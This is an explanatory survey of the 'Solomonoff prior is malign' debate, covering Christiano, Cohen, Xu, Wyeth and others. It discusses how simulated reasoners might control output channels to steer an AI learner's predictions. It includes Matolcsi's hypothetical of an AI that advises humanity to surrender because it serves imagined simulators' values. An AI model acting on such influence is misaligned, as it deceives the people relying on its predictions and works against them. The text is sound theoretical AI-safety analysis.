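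Christiano largely agreed with Kosoy, and said that for now the problem was likely a "deal-breaker" for any formal analysis of an AI. He also granted that something like the universal prior plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function. They still disagreed about how severe the problem is and whether it will go away once people understand the theory better. Kosoy thought it would affect most realistic AI systems, because they have to reason abstractly about a world much more complicated than themselves, and such reasoning can take Mu's incentives into account. Christiano had treated it as a problem mainly for designs that depend explicitly on a universal prior.

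A later commenter objected that Mu can interfere only with the AIs that it simulates. If every AI ignored simulation hypotheses, the simulated ones would end up with Mu's values, which would harm no one outside the simulations. The real AI would observe real humans and learn their values. Mu would have no influence over it unless it chose to take Mu seriously.

The policy would work if someone could specify which hypotheses to filter out, but another participant replied that it is unclear how to do this, and the objector conceded that they had overlooked this difficulty. A ban on every program that contains simulations would be far too broad, since the intended model computes a world that has computers in it, some of which run simulations. The policy needs a formal test of whether the person a program points to is an original or a copy, and nothing in the program labels the person as either.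 Taylor adds that aliens with enough spare galaxies could use "zoos", real planets set up to resemble naturally inhabited ones, and then no test for simulation would help.

### Goals defined by someone's considered judgment

Since nobody can write down human values as a formula, some proposals define an AI's goal as whatever a person would decide after thinking about it under good conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a mathematically precise version of it. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously cause a disaster.

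Christiano describes the construction in an answer to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*. The designers put a human in a box, record everything that goes in and comes out, and take the simplest model that fits the recording. They then define what this modelled person would do in a very favourable imaginary environment, with powerful computers and as much time as necessary. The person eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as it can. Nobody has to run the process, because the AI only has to reason about how it would turn out.

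The preference for simplicity applies in the first part, and a malign hypothesis would have to beat its rivals only there, where it has to reproduce one recording of fixed length. Everything the modelled person sees afterwards comes from the imaginary environment, so the simulated reasoners can tell that the recording is over and that their next outputs will define the AI's goal. In the water example, they needed a new false prediction for each plan they wanted. Here, one wrong inference determines everything the AI does from then on, and no later observation provides evidence against it, because the favourable environment doesn't exist.

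Christiano argues in the same answer that specifying a person is easier than one might think, because a slightly damaged model of a mind soon makes bad predictions and observations quickly rule it out. This is a good reply to the worry about accidental damage, but those observations don't rule out a malign hypothesis, which makes no bad predictions during the recording.

Christiano was aware of related dangers when the formalization came out. The post on hazards for formal specifications, which warned about simulators, had appeared four months earlier. In the discussion of the formalization, Christiano noted that an AI which assumed a universal distribution over its environment might conclude that it was living in a simulation, and that the simulator might have "some perverse motives". Christiano expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to solve this problem, but Kosoy's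 muman later cast doubt on that.

Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* applies a simpler version of the idea to single actions. It defines an action's value as how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI takes the action with the highest expected value. An advantage is that the designers don't have to settle difficult questions about decision theory beforehand, since the reflection would cover those too. But the AI's predictions of these ratings are never checked. In the water example, the panel at least rated the plan that the city carried out. Here, nobody ever goes through the idealised reflection, so even the actions the AI takes never get a considered rating. The record contains only hasty ratings, and a malign hypothesis could match all of them while making false predictions about the considered ones.

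Christiano now regards the boxed human as mostly superseded. His later version relies on easier predictions about real people living under the AI's protection, each of whom passes the decision to a slightly later version of themselves. He made the change partly because the original required an AI to reason about imaginary humans who were very unlike real ones and might reach different conclusions. A commenter doubted that the new version avoids this problem, because a long enough chain could end with a person in a future that the AI considers very unlikely and has had no reason to understand. The AI can observe the people early in the chain, so a malign hypothesis that got them wrong could lose weight. But the AI cannot observe the person at the end, whose judgment decides what it should do today, just as it could not observe the human in the imaginary environment.

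## Whether simulated reasoners would exist and want to steer a learner

A malign hypothesis requires a short program that computes a world containing reasoners, and those reasoners must want to steer the learner. Even critics of the argument mostly accept that such worlds exist, though every estimate of their program length is partly a guess. The motive is harder to establish, and Christiano has called it his main uncertainty.

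### Short programs for worlds with life

In the 2016 post, Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably compute worlds hospitable to life. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, a fixed table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. With one tape and two symbols, the table for a four-state machine has eight entries of four bits each, so describing the machine takes 32 bits.

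*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* works out a figure for a particular world, Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead. Xu adds up three lengths:

- The rule takes about 4 bytes. Programmers who compete to write short code have got it down to 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. A friend of Xu's thinks that the 6-byte version really contains about 4 bytes of information.
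- The starting pattern takes 8 bytes, with one bit for each cell of an 8-by-8 square.
- The reading rule, something like "read this cell every so many ticks", takes 2 bytes.

The total is 14 bytes, which Xu rounds up to "maybe 16", or 128 bits. Xu considers anything from 10 to 1000 bytes reasonable.

The code lengths are facts about particular languages, and Xu picks the most favourable one because the reasoners can concentrate on learners whose reference machine suits their world. The starting pattern is a guess. Xu points out that ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a variant called HighLife, but neither is close to intelligent. The estimate assumes that at least one of the roughly 18 billion billion possible patterns in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life, which nobody has shown. People have built working computers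 inside the Game of Life, so the rule allows for complicated reasoning, but they placed the cells deliberately, whereas the reasoners in a malign hypothesis have to arise from a simple start without a designer. The 2 bytes for the reading rule are also a guess, and Xu assumes that the inhabitants can control the cell.

The 8 bytes could also be too many. If many starting patterns would lead to intelligent life, their weights add up. If one in a thousand did, specifying the starting pattern would take about 10 bits, not 64. Michael Cohen, first author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, rejects most of Christiano's later steps but estimates that it takes only about 18 bits to get reasoners, with a range of 10 to 50.

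The reasoners may not need such a simple world. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024), the simulators can live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. We know that one such universe, ours, contains intelligent life, although nobody knows whether it is computable. But these simulators lose the advantage of simpler laws, so they have to gain weight in the prior some other way.

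### What the reasoners would gain

Christiano explains the motive with a story in which we are the simulated reasoners. In the very distant future, our descendants have spread through the universe, finished physics, and found that its laws fit a Turing machine with 22 states. They have also simulated vast numbers of other civilisations, and know that perhaps one in a million would use something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. Small Turing machines don't seem especially deep or meaningful to them, so they take the fit between physics and such a machine as a clue that their world might be a hypothesis in someone else's prior. That person's world may matter more than theirs, so they decide to use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence what that person concludes.

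Simulated reasoners could gain a lot by steering a learner. In Xu's example, a civilisation uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. Simulated reasoners who controlled that prediction could get the civilisation to run a program that contains them, and would then exist in a second universe with its own resources. Matolcsi similarly argues that simulating humanity on Earth takes few resources compared with the benefit of influencing decisions that shape the future of a whole universe.

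We can't observe how often civilisations would want to steer a learner, so Christiano looks at our own and gives a non-negligible probability to anything it has a plausible motive to do. Cohen's best guesses are 15 bits for deciding to imitate the data that important learners see and another 5 for deciding to deviate later, for a total of 20 bits, or about one civilisation in a million. Christiano finds that fraction surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

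The 5 bits come from an objection about survival. Cohen expects that inhabitants who think they are in a simulation will also think it stops as soon as their world's output is wrong. To them, a deliberate false prediction would be suicide in exchange for an uncertain effect on a world they will never see. Cohen therefore estimates that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output would be trying to stay in existence. Christiano replies that nobody runs all the programs in a universal prior. A learner can only reason about what those programs would do, so the inhabitants' world isn't running on a machine that someone might switch off. This answers the objection about survival, but makes it less clear how the inhabitants could affect the learner at all.

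### Acting with a small probability

A civilisation can devote fewer resources to an attack, on average, by deciding at random whether to attack. If it attacks with a probability of 1% and otherwise uses its resources for other things, the expected resources devoted to the attack fall by 99%. The weight of the attack falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

Christiano argues that simulated reasoners benefit from attacking less often when malign hypotheses have far more weight than the intended model. If malign hypotheses have 1000 times its weight, they hold 99.9% of the posterior, which is the weight left after the learner has taken the data into account. If the reasoners attack only half the time, they use half the resources and the odds fall to 500 to 1, but malign hypotheses still hold 99.8% of the posterior.

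Cohen objects that randomising reduces the benefits along with the drawbacks. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes could buy them with a probability of 1%, which would lower the expected price to $1 but also lower the chance of getting the shoes to 1%. A coin flip between two policies can't be worth more than the better of the two.

That is correct for shoes, but Christiano points out that the learner's prediction isn't proportional to the reasoners' weight. Suppose there are a thousand similar worlds, each with the same weight as the intended model. If all of them attack, they hold 99.9% of the posterior. If only ten attack, which takes 1% of the total effort, the other 990 drop out because they don't match the data, but the ten still hold 91%.

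A low probability of attacking is enough only if the malign hypotheses start with a large lead. If they start only 8 times ahead, attacking with a probability of 1% leaves them with about 7% of the posterior. The worlds must also act as if they shared a policy. When 999 other worlds are already attacking, one more adds almost nothing, so an inhabitant who considers only their own world's contribution has little reason to spend resources on an attack. Finally, Christiano's calculation assumes that the learner's beliefs respond to how likely the reasoners are to act, for instance because the reasoners committed to that probability early enough for the learner to take it into account.

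### Adversaria and Predictoria

Cole Wyeth, who was at first sceptical of the malign prior argument, explains it with two universes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. In Predictoria, someone uses a universal prior to make predictions. Adversaria is a simple computable universe where life evolves and a civilisation comes to want influence over Predictoria. The influence would be acausal, meaning that nothing physical passes between the two universes. The civilisation simulates many simple universes from the point of view of important decision makers, and intervenes in the simulations just after the important decisions. If Predictoria's learner gives weight to being in such a simulation, its predictions will include the interventions, so the civilisation can reward or punish decisions made in Predictoria.

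Wyeth lists what this would require. Adversaria must:

- have a short program;
- evolve intelligent life, without a definition of intelligence in the program;
- evolve it fairly quickly, because pointing to a very late moment may take many bits (a problem that Abram Demski noticed);
- care a great deal about influencing other computable universes;
- have enough computing power for the simulations;
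- perhaps coordinate with other universes that are attempting the same thing.

Predictoria must:

- be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise Adversaria has to run far more simulations before one of them matches it;
- be able to reason about Adversaria.

The need to specify a late moment is probably the least serious problem. Large round numbers take few bits to specify, and the intended model also has to specify a late moment, when the human starts giving feedback. The program could instead start reading when an unusual pattern appears, which would give the inhabitants as long as they like to prepare.

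Assuming that simulated reasoners would care about other universes is a bigger step. Wyeth suspects that caring about them may be a philosophical mistake, in which case wiser civilisations would be less likely to try to influence them. But Adversaria doesn't have to be typical. Christiano allows 10 bits for the rarity of such civilisations, a penalty that would matter little if the malign hypotheses were otherwise 100 bits ahead but would more than cancel a lead of 5 bits.

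Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously logically flawed, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### The cost of simulating other worlds

A program's running time doesn't reduce its weight in the prior, but it matters to the people simulated inside it. Before they can influence anyone, they have to search through possible universes, find places where someone uses a universal prior for an important decision, and work out what data the learner will have seen there. They could instead use that computing time for things they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

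Xu replies that the inhabitants need to do most of the search only once, and can then use the results to influence many universes. Xu adds that some universes will have far more computing power than others, and their inhabitants may be able to simulate simpler universes easily. Christiano likewise argues that the reasoners can do the calculations once and then send the results through many output channels.

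This reply is weakest where the data depend on exact history. To predict ten thousand ratings by one woman, the reasoners may need to know what she read as a child and how she slept last night. Xu concedes that this could require a very precise simulation. Christiano also considers this the hardest case, and allows that the need for such precision could make the actual universal prior benign once someone conditions it on real data. But he doesn't think this would protect a real AI that only reasons about the universal prior, because the AI couldn't tell an exact simulation from an inexact one any better than the simulators could.

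Another objection is that the reward is small, since many civilisations would be competing for the same influence. Christiano answers that this much competition would already make most of the weight malign. If few civilisations attack, each gains a lot of influence, so more will join until there is little left to gain.

Whether the answer works depends on how many resources an attack uses. Suppose the influence is worth 1000 units in total and each attacker has as much weight as the intended model, so that each of n attackers gets 1000/(n + 1) units. If an attack uses resources worth 10 units, civilisations can keep joining without a loss until there are 99 attackers, who together hold 99% of the weight. If an attack uses 400 units, only one civilisation attacks, and it holds half the weight. If an attack uses 600 units, nobody attacks. So the competition leads to a malign prior only if attacks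 use few resources compared with what they can win.

### Rivals with opposite aims

Civilisations that want different things might cancel out each other's influence on the learner. For each one that wants the learner to predict a high rating for some plan, there could be another that wants a low one. If they all expect this, they may not bother to attack.

Xu gives several reasons to doubt that the civilisations' influences would cancel out. On any given reference machine, the civilisation with the shortest program may have most of the malign weight. Civilisations with different values will also care about different decisions, so few may seriously compete to influence any particular one.

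Even if the malign hypotheses' influences cancelled, the predictions would be wrong. In the city that has a learner rate its water plans, suppose malign hypotheses hold 99% of the weight, and half of that weight predicts 100 for every plan while half predicts 0. The learner then predicts 50.4 for a plan that the panel would rate 90, and 49.6 for a plan that it would rate 5. The order is correct, but the bad plan would come out ahead if the malign weight on its rating shifted from an even split to 51% predicting 100 and 49% predicting 0. Wei Dai, in the comment that Wyeth quotes, similarly expects Predictoria to predict constant departures from its normal physics, perhaps in many directions, and to study their distribution instead of assuming that they cancel.

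Matolcsi describes how even a slight tilt could matter. Humanity is deciding whether to go to war with neighbouring aliens or give in to their demands, and asks an AI which choice humanity's president will approve of ten years later. The AI believes it is probably in a simulation, and estimates that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if humanity gives in, and recommends giving in.

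A commenter objected that without evidence about the simulators, they are no more likely to be on one side than on the other. Matolcsi answered that even simulators with very different values would all like us to hand power to an AI that works out what possible simulators want and serves those values. Another commenter, responding to Wyeth, argued that nobody can infer anything about the simulators' values from the simulation hypothesis, because it is compatible with everything. Wyeth replied that if there is only one universe like Adversaria, the universal prior will predict its values, and that if there are several, their values may have enough in common to push in the same direction. An idealised learner doesn't have to infer anyone's values, because it adds up what the programs print. The commenters' doubts do apply to an AI that can only estimate the result, because it needs to know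 something about those values.

The rivals could also bargain with each other. In the example with 99 attackers, each spends 10 units and gets 10 units of influence, so none of them comes out ahead. If they agreed that only nine of them would attack on behalf of everyone, those nine would hold 90% of the weight and gain 900 units while spending 90. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that civilisations would make such bargains early in their history to avoid the waste. Xu suggests a simpler arrangement for a hundred equally influential universes, in which each attacks with a probability of 1% and gets a hundredth of the resources on average.

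These civilisations can't talk to each other, so each has to work out what the others would agree to and trust them to do it. Wyeth doubts that this is easy, because inhabitants of computable universes can't compute the universal prior and may find it hard to reason about one another. Christiano expects such coordination to work well, but acknowledges that this is a minority view. Without a bargain, the attackers may waste more and influence the learner less consistently, but the intended model regains weight only if they give up.

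### If nobody uses the prior

Xu considers the possibility that everyone reasons as we do. If humans conclude that the universal prior is malign and refuse to use it for decisions, other civilisations may do the same. Nobody would then have a reason to attack the prior, because there would be no one to influence.

This outcome can't be stable if everyone understands it, because a prior that nobody attacks is safe to use, and once people use it, there is a reason to attack it again. Xu adds that some civilisations may not notice the danger or may be unable to coordinate. A civilisation with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation to the prior as soon as someone thought of it.

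But as nostalgebraist points out, the universal prior is uncomputable, so the reasoners cannot find anyone using it in a computable universe, and the fast procedures that people do use may give very little weight to slow programs that simulate whole worlds. The reasoners therefore have a motive to steer learners only if some learners are close enough to the ideal for the reasoners' weight to matter, and if the reasoners can understand those learners well enough to influence them.

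### Whether the reasoners' choice affects the learner

An idealised learner that ran every program would be causally connected to the simulated reasoners, because they would be part of its computation and a change in what they wrote would change its output. A learner in a computable world can only estimate what they would do. If it estimates that a certain civilisation would write a five at a certain spot, it will use that estimate whether or not any such civilisation ever writes one.

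The reasoners must decide whether to spend resources on an action that the learner never observes. Under causal decision theory, which judges actions by their effects, they should keep their resources. Under other theories, they should spend them if the learner's conclusion depends on the same reasoning that the civilisation uses to decide. If the learner predicts them well enough, their deciding to write the five is correlated with the learner having predicted it.

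Christiano concedes that the argument needs this connection. If only a small fraction of civilisations reason in the required way, the malign hypotheses lose weight accordingly, and if none do, "the whole argument breaks down". He expects many people to disagree with him mainly on this point.

He considers the argument most robust when the learner simulates part of the civilisation's history. The learner might simulate the early stages to see whether people there commit to influencing universal priors, then use the result to estimate what their descendants do. These people would then have an ordinary causal reason to commit, since they might be in the simulation, where their actions change the learner's conclusion. But the learner must have enough computing power to simulate them, and their descendants must keep the commitment when it no longer benefits them.

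## Whether simulated reasoners could control what their program outputs

A civilisation that wants to steer a learner has to get the right string into its program's output. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example of a channel we could control. One program in the prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could make it print any string we liked by moving iron around. The program is so complicated that it has hardly any weight, so controlling its output wouldn't achieve much. The third premise of Christiano's argument is that simulated reasoners can find and control channels with much more weight.

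In the 2016 post, Christiano supposes that the reasoners have fully worked out the physics of their world and can list the simplest ways to extract bits from that world. If the world is a grid that started with a single live cell, that cell's location is an obvious place to extract bits from. The reasoners write their message there and at other places that are simple to specify, and leave the rest of the world alone.

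A commenter on Xu's post asked what counts as the "output" of a simulated universe. In the Game of Life, it might be the final pattern on the grid, over which the inhabitants have little control. It might also be every state of the grid from first to last, but then, before anyone evolved, the program would have printed more bits than our universe could ever read. Xu answered that the prior contains all of these, because it pairs every computable world with every computable output channel, and that they differ only in how many bits they take to specify.

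Michael Cohen made the most detailed case against the premise in 2021, and Christiano answered in a long exchange of comments.

### A tape that the inhabitants can't see

Cohen describes the programs in the prior as Turing machines with several tapes. A read-only input tape supplies random bits. The machine can both read and write its work tapes, which contain the simulated world, and its output tape is write-only. A single table determines what the machine does on all the tapes, with an entry for each combination of the machine's state and the symbols it is reading. The universal prior is a mixture of all such machines, with more weight on those that have fewer states.

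Because the machine never reads the output tape, nothing on that tape can affect the simulated world. Even if the inhabitants worked out by experiment every rule that governs the work tapes, they would still have no evidence about the rules for output. They could not tell if one of the work tapes happened to hold an exact copy of the output.

Cohen counts the possibilities for a small machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, all using the symbols 0 and 1. The machine can read eight combinations of symbols in each state, so its instruction table has 80 entries. Each entry can make the machine output a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules, and specifying one takes about 127 bits. The inhabitants have to consider all these rules equally likely. Even if they discovered that state 7 organises the large-scale structure of their world, they still wouldn't know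 whether the machine outputs anything in that state.

For every machine that writes a 1 under some condition, there is also an equally likely machine that writes a 0 under that condition and is otherwise the same. Suppose the inhabitants value a 1 as the next output bit at 100 and a 0 at nothing. Any action that produces a 1 in one machine produces a 0 in the other, so every action is worth 50 on average. More intelligence wouldn't help them, just as it wouldn't help someone guess a random lock combination.

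Cohen also doubts that the inhabitants should focus on simple-looking places. If their program has a lot of weight once the learner has seen its data, it is presumably one of the simplest programs that print such data. A simple region is then the least likely source of the output, because a much simpler machine could print whatever happens there. The output more likely reflects something complicated, such as how their society develops. To influence it, they would have to change things that everyone else in their world cares about, without knowing which changes mattered. Cohen imagines them trying to show that virtue leads to good outcomes, in case someone in another world is watching, and considers this very unlikely to work.

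### Raising the weight of one string

Christiano accepts that the inhabitants can't know which output rule their machine has, and that they can't make 1s more common than 0s in the prior as a whole. But he thinks they can succeed anyway.

The same civilisation, with the same history, exists in a great many machines that differ only in their output rules. The learner adds up the weights of all the machines that match its data. The civilisation therefore has to make some of these machines print the right string, but its members don't need to know which ones.

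Suppose the feedback record so far is 0110, and the inhabitants want the learner to predict a 1 next. They send out the string 01101 as pulses of light, with a high frequency for each 1 and a low frequency for each 0. One machine prints a 1 for each high pulse and a 0 for each low pulse, so its output is 01101. A second machine does the reverse, so its output is 10010. The learner rules out the second machine because its first bit doesn't match the record, and the first machine predicts a 1. The plan would backfire only if a machine printed 01100, but that machine would need extra bits to treat the last pulse differently from the others.

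A wrong guess about the output rule wastes a channel but doesn't push the learner's prediction the wrong way. The civilisation loses one bit by not knowing which twin it is in, because half of its weight goes to the machine that drops out. The intended model also has a twin, which prints the human's ratings with the 0s and 1s swapped, so it loses the same bit and the odds between the civilisation and the intended model don't change.

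Christiano makes a similar point about the 3^80 rules. None of them would print a file of ratings stored on Earth, because a rule that finds one particular recording device and reads its contents needs many more states than the rules that run the physics. The comparison is therefore between rules that read the device and rules that read something the civilisation wrote on purpose. The civilisation is trying to make its data easy to find, whereas the people who made the device weren't and didn't know what machine they were in. The civilisation could also build its own recording device if that were the best option.

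To illustrate the size of the advantage, Christiano supposes that a fraction 2^(−1000) of output rules read a particular camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would be ahead by 400 bits. He made up both numbers, so they explain the comparison but are not evidence about the result.

The civilisation can also use many channels at once, though its inhabitants never find out whether any of them worked. It could run physics experiments at energies that never occur naturally and encode the string in the results, arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern, or build a quadrillion cameras. Most possible output rules would read none of these things, but most of those rules output gibberish and are eliminated anyway.

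Cohen objected that sensible agents don't act on guesses like this. Suppose someone can pull a lever that always pays 0.9 or one that is equally likely to pay 1 or 0. A sensible person takes the 0.9 rather than guessing at random that the second lever pays 1 and acting as if they knew it. Cohen thought that inhabitants would have to be irrational to treat a guess about their output rule as knowledge, and that a program would need extra bits to make them irrational.

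Christiano replied that the inhabitants wouldn't be confused about what they know. They want influence, and they choose whatever gets them the most of it for the resources they use. The two levers are also a poor comparison for a civilisation that can use many channels, since trying one usually doesn't rule out the others. But the reply assumes that the inhabitants want this kind of influence enough to spend resources on a tiny chance of success in any one machine, which again raises the question of their motives.

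### A hard drive and a single cell

Christiano's most concrete example supposes that our physics is the Game of Life. A data file on Earth would then be a pattern of magnetisation on part of a hard drive, spanning an enormous number of cells, and the drive would move through the grid at high speed with the Earth.

To print the file, a program would have to find the drive in the universe and follow it as it moved. It would then have to work out from the cells which way each tiny region was magnetised and turn the result into bits. Nothing about the individual cells marks them as data, and they mean something to us only because of how engineers designed the drive. An instruction like "whenever you update a cell with three live neighbours, write a 0" does none of this.

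A civilisation that knew it lived in the Game of Life could write the same data in a much more convenient form. With enormous engineering effort, it could make a single cell live or dead at successive time steps so that the cell's history spelled out the string. A program would then need to specify only the cell's position and the time to start reading.

The civilisation could also choose the cell's position carefully. If the world began with a few live cells in a small region and nothing elsewhere, more programs would read from that region than from any given region far away. The grid is infinite and its regions' shares of the programs can't add up to more than one, so a typical distant region's share must be close to zero.

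Copies of the data also help. If a program can read the data from any of a thousand equally likely places, the total weight goes up by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to shortening the description by about 10 bits. A quadrillion copies would be equivalent to shortening it by about 50 bits. The original file may have copies too, but three backups in equally convenient places would shorten its description by the equivalent of only 2 bits.

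The example shows why deliberate data could be easier to read than accidental data, but it doesn't measure the difference in a realistic world. Christiano says the example is unrealistic because our physics is nothing like the Game of Life, and because the Game of Life isn't a natural world for a Turing machine to compute. He thinks a more realistic example would make the point even stronger, but he doesn't work one out.

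Instead, he challenged Cohen to describe any plausible rule for reading the camera that didn't have a simpler counterpart under the civilisation's control. The rule might not use coordinates. It could try short ways of reading the world until it found an output with some special property, but then the civilisation could produce something with that property. Cohen granted that some output rules need fewer extra states than others, but questioned whether this was the right comparison.

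Christiano thinks the camera has two advantages, both of which he expects to be small. It exists earlier in history, and its world contains fewer structures that a rule like "find an interesting structure and read from it" could pick out. If broadcasting takes up a larger share of the civilisation's universe and history than cameras take up of the learner's, he thinks the civilisation will have an overwhelming advantage. He calls this conclusion tentative and says a new consideration could overturn it.

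### Channels that start too early or run too fast

The simplest channels may be ones that nobody can control. Xu discusses two versions of this objection in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

The first version concerns channels that are out of reach. A simple way to read the Game of Life is to sample one cell starting from the first tick, but intelligent life would take a very long time to appear. By then the program would have printed a huge number of bits that no one had chosen. Distance causes a similar problem in our own universe, because most of it is too far away for us ever to affect. If nearly all the simple channels are in the distant past or too far away, the others might have very little weight.

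Xu reports Christiano's answer that the intended model can't use those channels either. A program that predicts what someone will type has to start reading at a particular time and place, so it can't use the output of a cell at the beginning of the universe. Channels that begin with gibberish drop out of the sum no matter who controls them later.

This answer removes a disadvantage for the civilisation without giving it an advantage, as X4vier, who wrote one of the posts listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, pointed out to Christiano in 2018. Locating the data accounts for nearly all of the intended model's length, so the civilisation would gain nothing if it had just as much trouble with its channel. Christiano replied that the civilisation can pick the least awkward channel available, while the camera's location is fixed. He added that the civilisation can concentrate on important decisions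 and on learners whose prior favours its world. X4vier was satisfied with this.

Cohen raised the problem of timing again, arguing that most simple machines would start writing long before their inhabitants evolved. A machine that started later would need a cumbersome description of the condition for starting. Christiano gave the familiar answer that the machine could start after a long delay or an unusual trigger. If the trigger were an event that never occurs naturally, such as a collision at an unprecedented energy, the inhabitants would decide when the output began.

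In the other version, a program could sample a cell at every tick, which is a very simple rule. The inhabitants might be able to simulate the Earth, but they couldn't work out a new piece of Earth's data and set the cell to match before the next tick.

They could get around this by running the simulation first, storing the results and broadcasting them later at full speed. Xu allows that this might still fail, because it may be impossible to build a machine that sets a cell to any chosen value at every tick. Our own physics has limits of this kind, such as the speed of light. The inhabitants would then have to use the simplest channel they could control. A rule that reads the cell every million ticks isn't much longer than one that reads it every tick, so using a slower channel may add only a few bits to the program.

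Storing the data in advance works best when the program only prints output. Christiano was less certain about programs that also take input, though he expected the same approach to work. For example, an imitator's program might have to respond to a situation the learner has just encountered, and the inhabitants could replay stored data only if they had simulated that situation too.

### What Cohen conceded and what remained in dispute

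While explaining the position to Christiano, Cohen noticed that the inhabitants could make a particular 1,000-bit string more likely to appear in the output by writing it somewhere in their world, because the output is probably fairly simple to describe in terms of that world. Cohen withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are in a state of maximal uncertainty, saying that it "wasn't quite right", but still thought that their influence would be extremely limited and imprecise, however intelligent they were. They could try to compensate by imitating the data of only a few worlds, but then ours probably wouldn't be one of them.

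Slight influence could be enough for Christiano's plan, which is to get one particular string into the output. But the string has to come first, because a program that prints a million bits of something else before the correct record has already been ruled out. The plan therefore depends on rules that print nothing until the broadcast starts, and such rules take extra bits to specify. Cohen later guessed that finding a working channel would take about 40 bits, then lowered the guess to 25.

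The write-only tape makes it harder for the inhabitants to influence the learner, but doesn't prevent it. Christiano thought that the civilisation would win the comparison between channels by a huge margin, but Cohen never accepted this. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) call Christiano's case the "Cartesian Demon Argument" and include it among six arguments that they think are flawed.

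They still disagreed mainly about what to compare the civilisation's channel with. Christiano compared it with a rule for finding one camera on Earth. Cohen pointed out that the civilisation also has to pick that camera's data out of all the data it might want to copy, so both approaches have to specify the camera. A program could instead pick a data stream that matters to someone's decisions and print it directly. Cohen thought this might take fewer bits than a civilisation that evolves, finds a channel and decides to copy the same data. Christiano found it implausible that "pick an important data stream" would be simpler than every rule a civilisation could exploit, such as "print the string that occurs most often".

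## How much weight malign hypotheses would get

When two programs both fit the data, only their lengths matter, so testing premise 4 means adding up bits, which few people have tried. One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that a verbal argument makes the counting hard, and asked for at least rough numbers. Cohen attempted this near the end of his exchange with Christiano about output channels, and they ended up disagreeing more about the size of the answer than about almost anything else.

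### The two sums

For the woman who rated ten thousand news summaries, the intended model again consists of our laws of physics, our world's starting conditions and a pointer to her ratings.

A malign hypothesis has to account for:

- a simple world in which reasoners evolve;
- an output channel that they control;
- their decision to influence learners and to deviate later;
- their choice of her record as a target.

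The decision and the choice of target don't appear in the program's text, but both reduce the weight that reaches her record. If only one civilisation in a thousand makes the decision, the effect is equivalent to adding 10 bits to the program's length. If that civilisation then divides its channels equally among a million records, hers gets a millionth of them, which is equivalent to adding another 20 bits.

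The effective length of the malign hypotheses is the length of a single program that would have as much prior weight as all of them together. For example, eight programs of 103 bits have an effective length of 100 bits. The bit gap is the length of the intended model minus this effective length. With a gap of g bits, the odds are 2^g to 1 in favour of the malign hypotheses as long as they and the intended model both fit the data.

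| Bit gap | Odds, malign to intended | Malign share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1 to about a million | 0.0001% |
| −10 | 1 to 1024 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 30 | about a billion to 1 | 99.9999999% |

The malign hypotheses get between 1% and 99% of the weight only if the gap is between about −6.6 and 6.6 bits. Someone who thought every gap from −100 to 100 bits was equally likely would give this a probability of only 7%, and would give the other 93% to the simulated reasoners controlling nearly everything or nearly nothing. A designer may be able to tolerate a moderate lead for the malign hypotheses. In a comment on Xu's post, Christiano put the limit for one family of safeguards at about 30 bits, beyond which the malign hypotheses leave too little weight for anything else.

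### What both sides pay for

The reasoners' choice of target could be by far the largest item in the list. To aim at the woman's record, they have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might simulate, and then pick her record out of everything in our world. If they did this with the same weights as the prior, it would take as many bits as the whole intended model. The malign hypotheses would then always get less weight than the intended model, because they also need bits to specify the reasoners' own world, channel and decision.

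The reasoners don't choose blindly, though. They skip the worlds and places where nobody uses a universal prior for an important decision. The bits they save this way are the anthropic update, and the comparison reduces to

bit gap = anthropic update − (reasoners' world + channel + decision).

The bits needed to specify our laws of physics cancel out, because they count against both the malign hypotheses and the intended model. If the three items in brackets total 96 bits, as in Cohen's first estimates, the malign hypotheses get more weight than the intended model when the anthropic update is worth more than 96 bits.

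Christiano prefers to estimate the choice of target directly, as the logarithm of the number of predictions that the reasoners want to influence. He thinks this logarithm is fairly small and awkward to calculate as the difference between two giant numbers. Both methods give the same answer if the inputs are right, but subtracting makes it easier to see where the saving comes from.

### How large the anthropic update could be

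Most of the saving would come from the pointer. The observable universe has a volume of roughly 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so specifying one cubic metre and one second by bare coordinates takes about 326 bits, not including instructions for reading a hard drive. If a billion records in this universe were worth influencing, the reasoners could choose one with 30 bits, saving 296. Specifying their own world, channel and decision takes 96 bits, so their hypothesis would be 200 bits shorter overall than the intended model.

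These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why defenders of the argument expect such a large gap. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy describes the malign hypotheses' advantage as astronomical and attributes it to "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that connects a world to the learner's own inputs. Kosoy thinks this part adds much less complexity to malign hypotheses.

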